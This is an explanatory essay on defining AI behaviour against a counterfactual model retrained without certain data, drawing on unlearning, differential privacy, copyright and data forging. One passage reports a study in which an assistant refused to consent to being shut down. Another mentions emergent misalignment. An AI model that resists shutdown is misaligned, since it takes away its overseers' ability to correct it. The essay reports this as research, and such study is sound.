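# Specifying AI behaviour by reference to a model never trained on certain data

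## What it means to compare a model with one never trained on certain data

Most specifications of AI behaviour list what a model should do, what it should refuse, and rules for the cases in between. Another kind requires a model to behave as it would have if its developers had left certain material out of the training data. Researchers in privacy, copyright, debiasing and machine unlearning (removing data from models that have already trained on it) all use some version of this comparison, and people working on AI safety have adopted it more recently.

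Suppose a company has trained a large language model on web text that included several thousand documents on making viruses more dangerous. Its safety team asks that the model behave as if it had never been trained on them. The team then doesn't have to foresee every question a user might ask, because the right answer is whatever a model trained without those documents would give. Often that answer will be vague or wrong, but sometimes it will be correct, pieced together from ordinary biology textbooks. If a user pastes one of the documents into the conversation, that model may well use it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) observed this in language models they had trained without documents related to biological threats.

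The company has only one model, which was trained on everything, and the request compares it with a model trained without the documents, which nobody has built. Building that model would mean repeating the whole of training. O'Brien and colleagues did this at a small scale. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) from scratch, some on filtered data and one on all of it, so that anyone can compare the two kinds. For the largest models, a second run is rarely affordable. Sometimes only the filtered model exists. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how Evo 2 would have performed without the filtering.

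### Training as a random procedure

A training procedure, A, is everything the developers fix in advance, including the network's design, the optimisation method and the number of steps. Running A on a dataset, D, produces a slightly different model each time, because a network usually starts from random parameters and is trained on its examples in a random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, but the hardware's arithmetic can still differ slightly between runs with the same seed.

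A(D) is therefore a distribution of models, and each training run draws one model from it. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, also treats a trained model as a sample. *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) uses A(D) for a trained model and P(A(D)) for the distribution, but below, A(D) always means the distribution.

The forget set, S, contains the documents whose effect the company wants to remove, and the retain set, D∖S, is the rest of the training data. The original model is the one the company has, a single draw from A(D). The never-trained reference is A(D∖S), the distribution of models that the same procedure would have produced from the retain set alone. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) calls models drawn from this distribution "oracle" models, and many papers just say "the retrained model". A few use "reference model" for the original model, the reverse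 of the usage here.

In the strictest form of the request, an exact unlearning method takes the original model and the forget set and returns a draw from A(D∖S). The requirement applies to distributions rather than individual models, since two models would differ even if both came from the reference. Weaker versions require only that the distributions be close, in a sense the specification must define.

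Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, stress that a reference model retrained without the forget set can still get the forgotten examples right, because it generalises from the examples that remain. In their example, a photograph of a cat is labelled "chair". A model trained on the photograph can learn to answer "chair", but a model never trained on it would not. If the label had been correct and the data held thousands of other cats, leaving the photograph out would change almost nothing. Similarly, if a textbook in the retain set covers the same material as the virus documents, the reference model will learn that material from the textbook.

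### A toy example

An example with three numbers is enough to show most of the difficulties. Suppose the dataset D is 2, 4 and 9, and the training procedure A computes the mean and then adds random noise, drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The resulting "model" is a single number. The mean of D is 5, so the original model is a draw from a distribution centred on 5.

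If the forget set is the number 9, the retain set is 2 and 4, with a mean of 3. The never-trained reference is then a distribution centred on 3 with the same spread. The influence of the 9 is the change caused by including it, an average increase of 2. The added noise represents retraining noise, the differences between models trained on the same data with the same procedure.

Suppose the company's one training run returned 4. That number lies halfway between the two centres, and both distributions produce it equally often, so no one can tell from the 4 whether the 9 was in the data.

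Comparing one run with the 9 to one run without it helps, but only to a degree. The 9's true effect is to raise the result by 2, yet in about 8% of such pairs the run that includes it comes out lower. A single pair is much less reliable for a less extreme number. Dropping the 4 instead of the 9 moves the centre only from 5 to 5.5, and a pair of runs then gives the wrong direction more than a third of the time.

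### How each field came to the idea

The oldest of these uses comes from statistics. In 1974 Frank Hampel described influence functions, a way to calculate how much an estimate shifts when the weight on one observation changes slightly. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the technique into modern machine learning to explain why a model makes a given prediction. They asked how the prediction would change without a particular training point, and used influence functions because retraining once for every point was too slow. They wanted to diagnose the model by estimating how far it was from one trained without that point, and weren't particularly trying to bring it closer. Methods that estimate the influence of training data, usually without retraining, are now called data attribution.

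Differential privacy grew out of work on statistical databases such as censuses. *Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2006) starts from Tore Dalenius's 1977 goal that access to a database should reveal nothing about a person that one could not learn without it. Dwork proved that a useful database cannot, in general, meet this goal. In Dwork's example, someone knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. Once the database reveals that average, this person knows Gross's height, even if Gross is not in the database. Dwork therefore replaced the absolute promise with a relative one, under which any disclosure must be almost as likely whether or not a given person takes part. The comparison is again with the data minus something, but nobody names a forget set, because the promise covers every participant in advance.

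Research on unlearning began with the problem of deleting training data. Cao and Yang (2015) wrote *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* after the European Union's highest court had recognised a "right to be forgotten", under which Google had removed 171,183 links by October 2014. They wanted systems to run "as if the data had never existed", both for privacy and for security, since attackers can plant misleading examples in training data. Their method removed a single planted example from one malware detector in less than a second, while retraining took more than a day. It rewrites a learning algorithm so that it depends on the data only through a few sums, then subtracts the unwanted item's contribution from each. In the toy example, the sums are the total, 15, and the count, 3. Removing the 9 leaves 6 and 2, which gives a mean of 3. Adding fresh noise to that mean produces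 a true draw from the reference, with no retraining.

Neural networks do not reduce to a handful of sums. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), which reports on a public competition, notes that the only known exact method for them is to retrain all or part of the model from scratch. Cao and Yang noticed a further problem, which is that randomness can make retraining produce different models. They therefore counted unlearning as complete if the result agreed with any one of the possible retrained systems. This rule is reasonable for algorithms that always settle on the same answer. In the toy example it requires no change, because retraining without the 9 returns 5 or more about 2% of the time, so the company could leave its model at 5 and still comply. Later definitions therefore compare whole distributions.

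Early research on debiasing studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Embeddings pick up stereotypes from text, for instance by placing male terms nearer to science and female terms nearer to art. To trace these associations to their sources, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, defined a document's contribution as the bias of the embedding minus the bias of one retrained without that document. An analyst can then look for the documents whose removal would reduce bias most.

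Copyright was the last area to adopt this kind of comparison, which it based on law. To prove infringement in the United States, a plaintiff must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar to it. Two poets who independently write the same poem have not copied anything. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) applies this idea by comparing a model with a "safe" one trained without access to the work. If the real model is hardly more likely than the safe one to produce something similar, any resemblance is close to coincidence. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that models can meet this standard and still allow word-for-word copying, and offers a different counterfactual definition.

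These fields have borrowed from one another. Brunet and colleagues adapted influence functions to avoid retraining for every document, and the formal definitions of unlearning are modelled on differential privacy. But the fields are not a single research programme, and they disagree about what a good result would be, so a success under one definition has to be argued for again under another. Cao and Yang thought differential privacy too blunt for services that depend on accurate personal data. Vyas and colleagues describe a model whose weights encode its entire training set. It would violate differential privacy completely, yet it might satisfy copyright law as long as its outputs never resembled the protected works.

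### Why alignment researchers took it up

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, were interested for two reasons. One was that models can retain hazardous knowledge. *Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely Scoped LLMs*, a post that scasper published in December 2023, argued that language models should know only what they need to. Safety training often leaves harmful capabilities in place, and a small amount of further training can bring them back, whereas a model that never acquired them would have none to restore. The post cites a case in which as few as ten examples were enough to bring them back.

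This comparison is harder to use for removing dangerous capabilities than for protecting privacy. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) regard privacy as the most viable use of unlearning, because a deletion request identifies specific data. Dangerous capabilities are harder to specify, and a model may reconstruct one from harmless knowledge that it keeps.

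The other reason is that a model can pick up bad behaviour from its data. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) looked for the training passages that most influenced an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For a model with 52 billion, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a lonely computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay, which suggests that the larger model was drawing on a theme. This does not show how the model would reply if it were retrained without the scene, and Grosse and colleagues warn that influence functions match actual retraining poorly in neural networks.

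More recent work tries to identify the examples that cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that removing the examples ranked highest by attribution reliably changes how misaligned the model becomes. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that the most damaging examples differ between models, so a list made for one may not work for another.

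### Three questions for anyone writing such a specification

The phrase "as if it had never read the documents" can mean very different things, so it doesn't define the reference on its own. Li, Chen and Ding (2026), in *CiPO*, ask what a model would say had it never been exposed to certain knowledge. To produce the answer, they prompt the original model to invent different facts and a line of reasoning that leads to them. That may be a useful way to suppress information, but an invented answer is not evidence of what a retrained model would say. Even in the toy example, someone has to decide whether another number replaces the 9.

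Retraining without the excluded data is easy when the whole dataset is three numbers, but for a large language model, the person judging compliance will usually have to estimate the result from smaller models or rely on a prediction.

The retrained model's behaviour may vary from one training run to the next. If removing the forget set changes behaviour less than changing the random seed does, a comparison with a single retrained model is not very informative.

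These questions come up at every stage of the work. Whoever writes the specification must first decide what to remove and what to keep the same, and then how close to the reference is close enough. Copyright is a worked example of both choices. The next step is to measure how much retrained models differ from one another, because no test can require a closer match than that. Someone then has to build the reference or predict it, as researchers have tried to do for bias and misaligned behaviour. This has to happen before anyone can move an existing model towards the reference or test the model against it. The safety team may still find that it wanted something else, because a model never trained on the virus documents might work out their contents from the textbooks.

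## Stating exactly what is removed and what stays the same

The safety team in the earlier example presumably found its several thousand virus documents with a search, and searches miss documents. If the training data contain another thousand of the same kind, someone has to specify whether the reference model is trained on them.

### The listed documents or everything like them

Triantafillou and colleagues call the two answers untraining and unlearning, though most papers use "unlearning" for both. Untraining a forget set S means matching the never-trained reference A(D∖S), which excludes only the listed examples. Unlearning treats S as a sample from a larger set, S_full, which holds every example in D of some behaviour or concept, and its target is A(D∖S_full). In the toy example, with the data 2, 4 and 9, untraining the 9 gives a reference centred on 3. If the 9 is a sample of "numbers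 above 3", unlearning also removes the 4, and the centre moves to 2.

A dataset of shapes illustrates the difference between removing specific examples and removing a concept. The forget set is two circles and a star, and the remaining data include several more circles but fewer stars. A model never trained on the forget set still gets the two circles right, because it learned from the remaining circles, but it gets the star wrong. A model that has unlearned "being a circle or a star" gets all circles and stars wrong, including those outside the forget set.

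An example's memorisation score is the probability that a model trained on D gets it right, minus the same probability for a model trained on D without that example. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that if every score in the forget set is close to zero, untraining should leave the model as it is, while unlearning the behaviour would take a substantial modification. This is plausible for a few ordinary cat photographs among thousands. It is less safe for a large forget set, because the score is calculated by leaving out one example at a time. With a thousand near-copies of one document, each copy can score about zero because the other 999 make up for its absence, even though all of the model's knowledge of the subject may come from those copies.

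The safety team almost certainly wants unlearning in the narrow sense, which is harder to specify. A few thousand virus documents are also a sample of virology papers, laboratory protocols and scientific English, and the list alone doesn't show which of these the team meant. The team needs to define the behaviour in writing and use the list as illustration. Methods built for untraining may not be enough. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which such methods failed badly when the developers had found only some of the corrupted examples.

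Some abilities have no S_full. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge detection, the ability to find outlines in an image. A model may learn this from many different training examples, so there is no natural subset to remove. Their definition excludes such abilities. The safety team could face the same problem if it is worried about skill at planning experiments, which a model can learn from almost any science text. A rule about behaviour might then work better than a rule about data.

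### Copies, summaries and the gap they leave

After the team removes every document that meets its definition, the data may still contain a review article that quotes two of them, a forum post that summarises a third, and practice questions that an earlier model wrote after training on all of them. Cao and Yang wanted systems to forget data "and their lineages", but the formal definitions above only subtract one set from another, so a summary of a removed document stays unless somebody includes it in the set to be removed.

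Causal models help to separate two counterfactuals here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that to evaluate "if A had happened" in such a model, one disconnects A from its causes, sets it to the desired value, and updates everything that depends on it. If the team intervenes on the dataset, by deleting files just before training, the quotations and summaries stay, because they don't depend on those files being in the dataset. If it intervenes on the world, so that nobody ever published the documents, the quotations disappear, but so does any later research that built on the documents, and no one can say what the scientists would have written instead.

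Intervening on the dataset is the only version anyone can carry out. The team can get most of the benefit of the other version by also listing the kinds of derived text to delete, as Cohen's clean-room definition does for derivative works in copyright. Text written by earlier models is the hardest kind to handle, because it may carry traces of the documents even where it never mentions viruses. Removing those traces completely would mean retraining the earlier models too, or leaving out everything they wrote.

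The team must also decide what, if anything, replaces the removed data S. If it adds replacement data R, the reference becomes A((D∖S)∪R) instead of A(D∖S). In the toy example, replacing the 9 with a 6 lowers the centre by only 1, half as much as dropping it, so the 9's influence depends on this choice. Similarly, a developer could delete the photograph of a cat labelled "chair" or correct its label. Model editing, which changes particular facts in a trained model, needs a replacement. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest that its reference could be the model that would have resulted from training on the desired facts from the start.

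Similarly, some definitions of differential privacy compare datasets with and without one person's record, while others replace the record with a different one. Triantafillou and colleagues note that a differentially private algorithm automatically meets a corresponding untraining requirement for a single deletion, but they state this only for the version based on adding or removing a record.

Leaving the gap empty also changes the training schedule. The reference either trains on the remaining documents a little more often, if the number of training steps stays the same, or takes fewer steps, if the number of passes through the data stays the same. This hardly matters when a few thousand documents are removed out of billions, but it could matter a good deal if a team removes all of biology, because the reference might then differ from the original model just because it trained on less text.

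### Which training procedure

The reference also needs a training procedure, but one version of the requirement in *Attribute-to-Delete* doesn't specify which. The distribution of models that an unlearning method produces must be within a distance ε of safe(S), which can be any distribution of useful models that doesn't depend on the forget set. A different learning algorithm run on the retain set would qualify, and so would ensembles, which combine several models. *Attribute-to-Delete* therefore calls the choice "somewhat arbitrary", though it uses A(D∖S), the original algorithm run on the retain set, unless it says otherwise.

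How much harm this does depends on the purpose. Someone who has asked a company to delete their records wants a result that doesn't depend on those records, so any of these distributions would do. The safety team wants to know how the model should answer particular questions, and models trained on the same retain set by two different procedures may answer them differently. The freedom to choose the procedure is also easy to abuse. In the toy example, the company's one run returned 4. If the procedure returned the largest number in the data plus noise, instead of the mean plus noise, the reference without the 9 would be centred on 4. That reference doesn't depend on the 9 either, but the untouched model would look perfect when measured against it.

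The team can fix this by naming the training procedure before anyone looks at the model. The original procedure, A, is the natural default because then only the data differ between the two distributions. If it can afford to, the team could also train under a second reasonable procedure and treat any question on which the two disagree as unsettled by the specification. The arbitrary choice of procedure would then narrow what the specification covers without making it meaningless.

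"The original procedure" also needs defining. Developers usually choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, by trial and error on the full dataset, and they might have chosen others without the virus documents. Language models also go through several stages, typically pretraining on a huge body of text, then training on example conversations, and then reinforcement learning. A reference that stopped after pretraining would differ from the company's assistant in nearly every reply, for reasons unrelated to viruses. The reference should therefore go through the same stages in the same order. A theorem about training order, discussed later, limits what methods that adjust an existing model can achieve.

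### When the model shapes its own data

In the cases so far, the training data existed before training began. In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives a reward and adjusts, and each adjustment affects what it does next and therefore the data it later trains on. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) works out what "without this example" can mean in that setting.

Rege's learner goes through a fixed number of rounds. In each round it has an interaction, whose probabilities may depend on the learner's current state, and then updates its state. A weight controls how much it learns from each interaction, and in ordinary training every weight is 1. Setting one weight to 0 means the learner still has the interaction but doesn't update on it, which is closer to "never trained on" than to "never happened".

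The changed learner can then continue in two ways. Under replay, it goes through the original learner's later interactions, while under recollection it acts for itself and gathers new ones. Suppose a learner faces two slot machines. Machine A pays nothing in round one, so the learner tries machine B in round two, and B pays. If we remove what it learned in round one, the learner still gets B's payout under replay and comes to favour B. Under recollection, it may well play A again and never find out that B pays.

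To make this exact, let F be a score for the final model, such as its expected reward. The replay effect is the change in F when the changed learner goes through the recorded log. Rege's preferred target, the interventional effect, keeps the history fixed up to and including the round in question, then compares the average F when the changed learner collects its own later data with the average F when the original learner does. For small changes in the weight, measured as rates of change, the two are related by

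interventional effect = average replay effect + Σ (change in probability of c) × F(final model after c),

where the sum runs over every possible continuation c. With a fixed dataset the last term is zero, because the model cannot change what it reads next. Replay and recollection then agree, and this is why the question never arose for the three numbers.

Even complete replay records do not determine the interventional effect. Rege shows that two environments can match in how likely every continuation was for the original learner and in how the changed learner would end up after each one. They can still have different interventional effects, because they respond differently to a changed learner. Rege also proves that in some two-round problems with two machines, the replay effect is negative and the interventional effect is positive, so replay can give the wrong direction as well as the wrong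 size.

In favourable cases, an analyst can reweight the recorded continuations by how much more likely the changed learner was than the original to take the same actions. This requires that the learner affects its data only through its own actions, that the probabilities of those actions are known, and that the original learner had some chance of taking any action the changed learner might take. Training a language model on a fixed list of prompts with a fixed grader roughly meets these conditions, although the weights could become very noisy for long answers. A chatbot whose users ask different questions depending on its earlier replies does not, unless someone knows how the users react. The gap between the two effects also shrinks with the square of the learning rate, as long as the steps are small enough and the learner keeps trying both machines. Rege also describes a compromise, with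 a bound on the resulting error, that lets the later data respond for a limited number of rounds and then freezes how they arise.

Rege's theory concerns one event in one run, but the safety team faces the same choice with its virus documents. Some of the answers the original model wrote during reinforcement learning may contain what it had learned from those documents. Replaying them would train the reference on derived material that the team had just removed from the pretraining data. Recollection is the better choice here because it avoids this, though it probably makes the reference vary more from run to run.

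### Why no single model would have resulted

Deciding how to treat summaries, replacements and procedures is a way of saying which possible worlds are closest to ours. On the account that Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed around 1970, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true when C holds in the closest worlds where A holds. "Closest" usually means most similar, and Lewis accepted that similarity is vague, since counterfactuals are vague in the same way. But training is random, so even a complete set of decisions leaves many worlds equally close, each with a different model.

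Stalnaker and Lewis disagreed about such ties, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* recounts. For a coin that nobody tossed, Stalnaker held that either "it would have landed heads" or "it would have landed tails" must be true, though it can be indeterminate which. Lewis allowed both to be false. Hájek, in *Most Counterfactuals are False*, sides with Lewis and retells Stalnaker's story of Tweedledee and Tweedledum arguing about a coin toss. If someone takes the coin after it has landed, one of them is right, even if they never learn which. If someone takes it before the toss, Hájek thinks both are wrong, because the set-up fixes only the chance of heads and not how the toss would have come out.

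In Hájek's view, a high chance of an outcome isn't enough to say that it would happen. Suppose a coin has a 0.999999 chance of heads and is tossed 100 million times. If a high chance were enough, each toss would land heads, and so all of them would. But the chance of that is about 4 in 10^44, so by the same rule they would not all land heads. Specifications can make the same mistake. Suppose 99% of retrained models refuse any given dangerous question, independently from one question to the next. If a specification says "the retrained model would refuse" beside each of a thousand questions, almost no model from the reference itself would meet it, because the chance that one retrained model refuses them all is about 1 in 23,000.

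Hájek's wider claim, that most everyday counterfactuals are false, is much disputed. Some philosophers reply that we rightly ignore freak events when we say that a dropped glass would fall, but this reply is little help here because differences between training runs are not freak events. Others hold that there are facts about what would have happened, which we may be unable to know, but a person judging compliance can't use a fact that nobody can know. Hájek (2014), in *Probabilities of counterfactuals and counterfactual probabilities*, discusses Dorothy Edgington's view that counterfactuals have probabilities but are neither true nor false. Hájek objects that probabilities should guide bets, and a bet on a toss that never took place is called off.

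These disputes don't affect claims about the chances themselves. Without the 9, the toy procedure would have had about a 68% chance of returning a number between 2 and 4, and it might have returned 5. There is no similar basis for saying that it would have returned 3.4. The standard framework in medical statistics assumes that each patient has a definite outcome with the treatment and another without it, but *The Logic of Counterfactuals and the Epistemology of Causal Inference* (Lin, 2024) shows that one of the framework's central methods for estimating average effects works without that assumption. The average influence of the virus documents likewise makes sense even if there is no fact about what one particular run would have produced.

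Requiring the same seed narrows the reference to a single model, which makes sense when removing data leaves the noise unchanged. In the toy example, the run that gave 4 was 5 with noise of −1, and the same noise without the 9 gives 2. People reason similarly when they decline to bet on heads and the coin lands heads. It seems true that they would have won, because betting would not have affected the coin. In a neural network, however, the seed usually determines the order of the training documents, and removing some of them changes the order that the same seed produces. A run with the same seed is then just one more draw from the reference.

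### A specification with the choices filled in

For the safety team, a version that settles all of these questions might read as follows.

The assistant should behave like a model drawn at random from those that the following procedure would produce.

1. Remove from the pretraining data every document that meets the attached definition of a method for making viruses more dangerous, whether or not it is on the attached list. Keep general biology textbooks, even where a reader could work out such a method from them.
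2. Remove quotations, translations and summaries of those documents that pass on any part of a method, and all text written by models that trained on them. Keep news reports that only mention that the documents exist.
3. Replace what was removed with the same amount of text, drawn at random from unused pages of the same web crawl that pass the same checks.
4. Use the original code, network design and settings, without adjusting them to the new data. Run pretraining, training on example conversations and reinforcement learning in that order.
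5. In reinforcement learning, let each new model write its own answers to the original prompts, under the original grading rules. Leave out the original model's answers and any prompts that testers wrote in response to them.
6. Use a fresh seed for every run, and state each requirement as a probability across runs. No single retrained model is the standard.

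## Choosing how close to the reference is close enough

The last clause of that specification expresses each requirement as a probability across training runs, but it doesn't set a limit on how far the probabilities may differ. The comparison has to be between distributions, because checking whether the modified model is close to a single model retrained without the forget set is unreliable. In the toy example, retraining without the 9 returns 3 plus noise. If "close" means within 1, two such retrainings fail to match each other about 48% of the time, while an unmodified model still passes about 22% of the time. A tighter limit would fail more retrained models, and a looser one would pass more unmodified models.

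### Exact and approximate unlearning

Exact unlearning, in which the returned models have the same distribution as retrained ones, doesn't always require changing the model. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, gave this definition for training procedures that involve chance and applied it to k-means, which sorts data into groups and describes each group by its centre. One of their two methods rounds the centres to a grid, so removing a single point usually leaves the rounded centres unchanged. The method checks whether they would have moved and retrains only if they would. On average across six datasets, the two methods were more than 100 times as fast as the standard algorithm.

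For large neural networks exact unlearning is rarely affordable, so most work allows some difference. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give a general form, which is to choose a distance between distributions and a limit on it. The most common choice has two parameters, ε and δ. Write U(W) for the probability that an unlearning method returns a model in some set W, and R(W) for the probability that retraining without the forget set does. The method achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every possible set W,

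U(W) ≤ e^ε × R(W) + δ

R(W) ≤ e^ε × U(W) + δ

For the safety team, W might be the set of models that correctly answer a certain question about viruses. Under the first inequality, unlearned models can't fall in W much more often than retrained ones, which rules out a method that leaves the knowledge in place. Under the second, they can't fall in W much less often, which rules out a method that goes too far, for instance by making the model refuse a question that most retrained models would answer from the textbooks they were trained on.

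Suppose 20% of retrained models get the question right. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, between 17% and 23% of unlearned models may get it right. With ε = 1 and the same δ, the range is 7% to 55%, which is probably too loose for a question that matters. Unlike ε, δ can allow complete failures. A method that usually matches the reference perfectly but leaves the model untouched one time in 100 satisfies both inequalities with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01. This is why privacy researchers usually want δ to be tiny.

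In the toy example, the results follow a bell curve centred on 5 if the model is left alone and one centred on 3 if it is retrained. Suppose W is all results above 4.5. Leaving the model alone gives a result in W 69% of the time, and retraining does so 6.7% of the time. With ε = 1, the first inequality multiplies the 6.7% by e (about 2.72), which gives 18%. δ has to cover the remaining 51 percentage points. No other choice of W needs a larger δ, so δ is about 0.51.

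Now suppose the company subtracts 1.8 from whatever its training run returned, which moves the centre to 3.2. A δ of about 0.04 is then enough even at the stricter ε = 0.1. At ε = 1, the required δ falls to about 2 in 100 million.

Another common measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, summarises the difference in a single number. It averages, over models drawn from one distribution, the logarithm of how many times more likely each model is under that distribution than under the other. For two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, it equals half the squared distance between their centres. Leaving the model at 5 therefore gives 2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and moving it to 3.2 gives 0.02. KL is easier to compare across methods, but because it is an average, it can hide a rare, serious failure that a small δ would forbid. KLoM, a test based on KL, compares the outputs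 of many unlearned and retrained models.

### Which models the unlearned one has to match

Definitions differ in what they compare the unlearned model with. The one that Sekhari, Acharya, Kamath and Suresh proposed in 2021 compares it with what the unlearning method returns when given a retrained model and an empty list of deletions, rather than with the retrained model itself. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) states this definition in full. A method that always returned 0 would satisfy it with ε = 0, because it would return 0 in both cases. Sekhari and colleagues therefore also measured how many examples a method could remove before its accuracy fell too far.

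That works for privacy, since a constant reveals nothing about anyone. The safety team, however, wants the answers a retrained model would give, so it should insist on R as defined above.

The version by Sekhari and colleagues also lets the method use stored information about the training data, which it sometimes needs. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove that different datasets can produce the same trained model but require very different results after the same deletion. This problem also arises in the toy example. The numbers 2, 4 and 9 have a mean of 5, and so do 1 and 9. Removing the 9 should move the centre to 3 in the first case and to 1 in the second, but a method given only the model and the 9 cannot distinguish the two cases. If the company had kept a count of its data, the method could calculate the correct centre. Radić and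 colleagues point out that ordinary training may discard information that a later deletion needs.

### The same weights, with and without the forgotten example

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that an auditor cannot establish whether a model was trained without a particular example by inspecting its weights, or parameters. A neural network trains in small steps, each of which moves the weights in a direction averaged over a batch of examples. Different batches can have almost the same average. A dishonest company can therefore go through its training log and replace each batch containing the example it is supposed to forget with another that would have moved the weights almost identically. This substitution, called forging, produces a plausible record of training without the example that ends at exactly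 the weights the company already has.

Thudi and colleagues tried forging training steps on a small network that reads handwritten digits. They drew random batches from the remaining data and kept the batch whose step came closest to the recorded one. With batches of 1,000 images, the weights after the forged step differed from the recorded weights by about one part in a million, measured as a distance in weight space. Larger batches made forging much easier, as their theory predicts.

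If the same weights can arise with and without an example, a company may meet the requirement "close to the weights of a model never trained on it" by doing nothing. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only for the algorithm, and that someone has to check that the company ran it. They are right about a single set of weights, but this doesn't refute the (ε, δ) definition, which compares distributions. Forging shows that a model could have arisen without the example, but it is little evidence of how often it would have. To make the two distributions equal, the forger has to change how training selects its batches, which the specification above forbids by fixing the original procedure.

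A single model can still provide evidence. The company's 4 was equally likely with and without the 9, but a 6 would have been about 55 times as likely with the 9. Similarly, an assistant that recites a virus document word for word was almost certainly trained on it, though one that doesn't recite it may have been too.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) replied to Thudi and colleagues in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. They repeated training steps recorded in the log to measure how much the results vary when nobody is cheating. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, its errors were at least 10,000 times the largest honest error at ordinary precision, and about 100 times at bfloat16, a coarser number format, so a verifier who holds the log would notice. When the forger replaced only one example in a batch of 100 and training used bfloat16, the errors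 were sometimes no larger than honest ones, though not consistently throughout training. The threshold is also hard to set, because an honest log from one type of graphics card can fail a limit calibrated on another.

In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the data points able to imitate a given training step occupy a vanishingly small part of the space of possible data. A forger who needs a very precise match would therefore have to construct unusual examples, which an auditor could look for. The result is less reassuring about rough matches, which Thudi and colleagues made from ordinary training images. Together, the two replies suggest that a forger must either leave visible errors or use odd-looking data.

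Both replies depend on the auditor being able to see the log. Thudi and colleagues suggested that the company instead use verifiable computation to supply a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed program. *zkUnlearner* (2025) develops such a scheme, with defences against two known forging attacks. But a customer who asks a company to delete a record usually sees neither a log nor a proof. According to *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026), no verification method is yet both accurate and widely applicable.

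### Differential privacy as a promise made in advance

Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced the formal definition of differential privacy in 2006. In the version with δ that Huang and Canonne use, a training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set of models W,

P(A(D) falls in W) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) falls in W) + δ

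Whichever record the company leaves out, the distribution of trained models barely changes.

If D′ is D without one person's record, then A(D′) is the reference for deleting that record, so the company can honour the deletion request by removing the record from storage without changing the model. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (2022) restates a theorem by Sekhari and colleagues about this case, in which the removal method returns the trained model.

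The toy procedure is not private with three numbers. Suppose instead that the company had 1,000 numbers between 0 and 10. Leaving out any one of them would change the mean by at most 0.01, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 would hide that change. Leaving out 100 of them could change the mean by as much as 1, which the same noise would not hide.

The guarantee therefore weakens as more records are deleted. A procedure that is private for one record with parameter ε guarantees only kε for a group of k records. With ε = 1 and k = 10, probabilities may differ by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. The original model could then always do something that only one retrained model in 22,000 would do. δ also grows, to at most k × e^(kε) times its original value. These are worst-case limits, and the actual change may be far smaller, but the guarantee no longer rules out anything of interest.

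Huang and Canonne worked out how many deletions a method can handle if it stores only the model. For convex problems, where training has no false minima to get stuck in, the number is on the order of nεα / √(d × log(1/δ)), where n is the number of records, d the number of parameters and α the extra error the company will tolerate. Quadrupling the number of parameters halves the number of deletions. In the worst case, no method that stores only the model can do better.

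The safety team has several thousand documents to remove, so a private training procedure would guarantee it almost nothing and would not stop the model from learning their contents. Privacy limits how much any one record can affect the model, but the model can still learn a fact that appears in thousands of records. This is intended, since researchers should still be able to learn from a private medical study that smoking causes cancer. The same limit makes privacy a possible way to protect copyright, provided a work does not appear in too many records.

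### What privacy cost one language model

Google's VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, shows what this guarantee requires in practice. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), all of its pretraining was differentially private, with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The developers limited how much each example could change the weights in a training step, then added noise. They used batches of about 518,000 examples to keep the noise small relative to the training signal.

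The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), but one person's data may span several sequences. A long document takes up more than one. The training mixture could also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each copy separately. By the rule for groups, ε for seven sequences is 14, and the permitted factor is about 1.2 million.

The model announcement *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) describes the model's guarantee in terms very close to a never-trained reference. If a fact appears in only one training sequence, the model's answers will be statistically similar to those of a model never trained on that sequence, though it can generally supply facts that appear in many sequences. The developers also prompted VaultGemma with the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages. It completed none of them, even approximately,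 whereas every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorised some.

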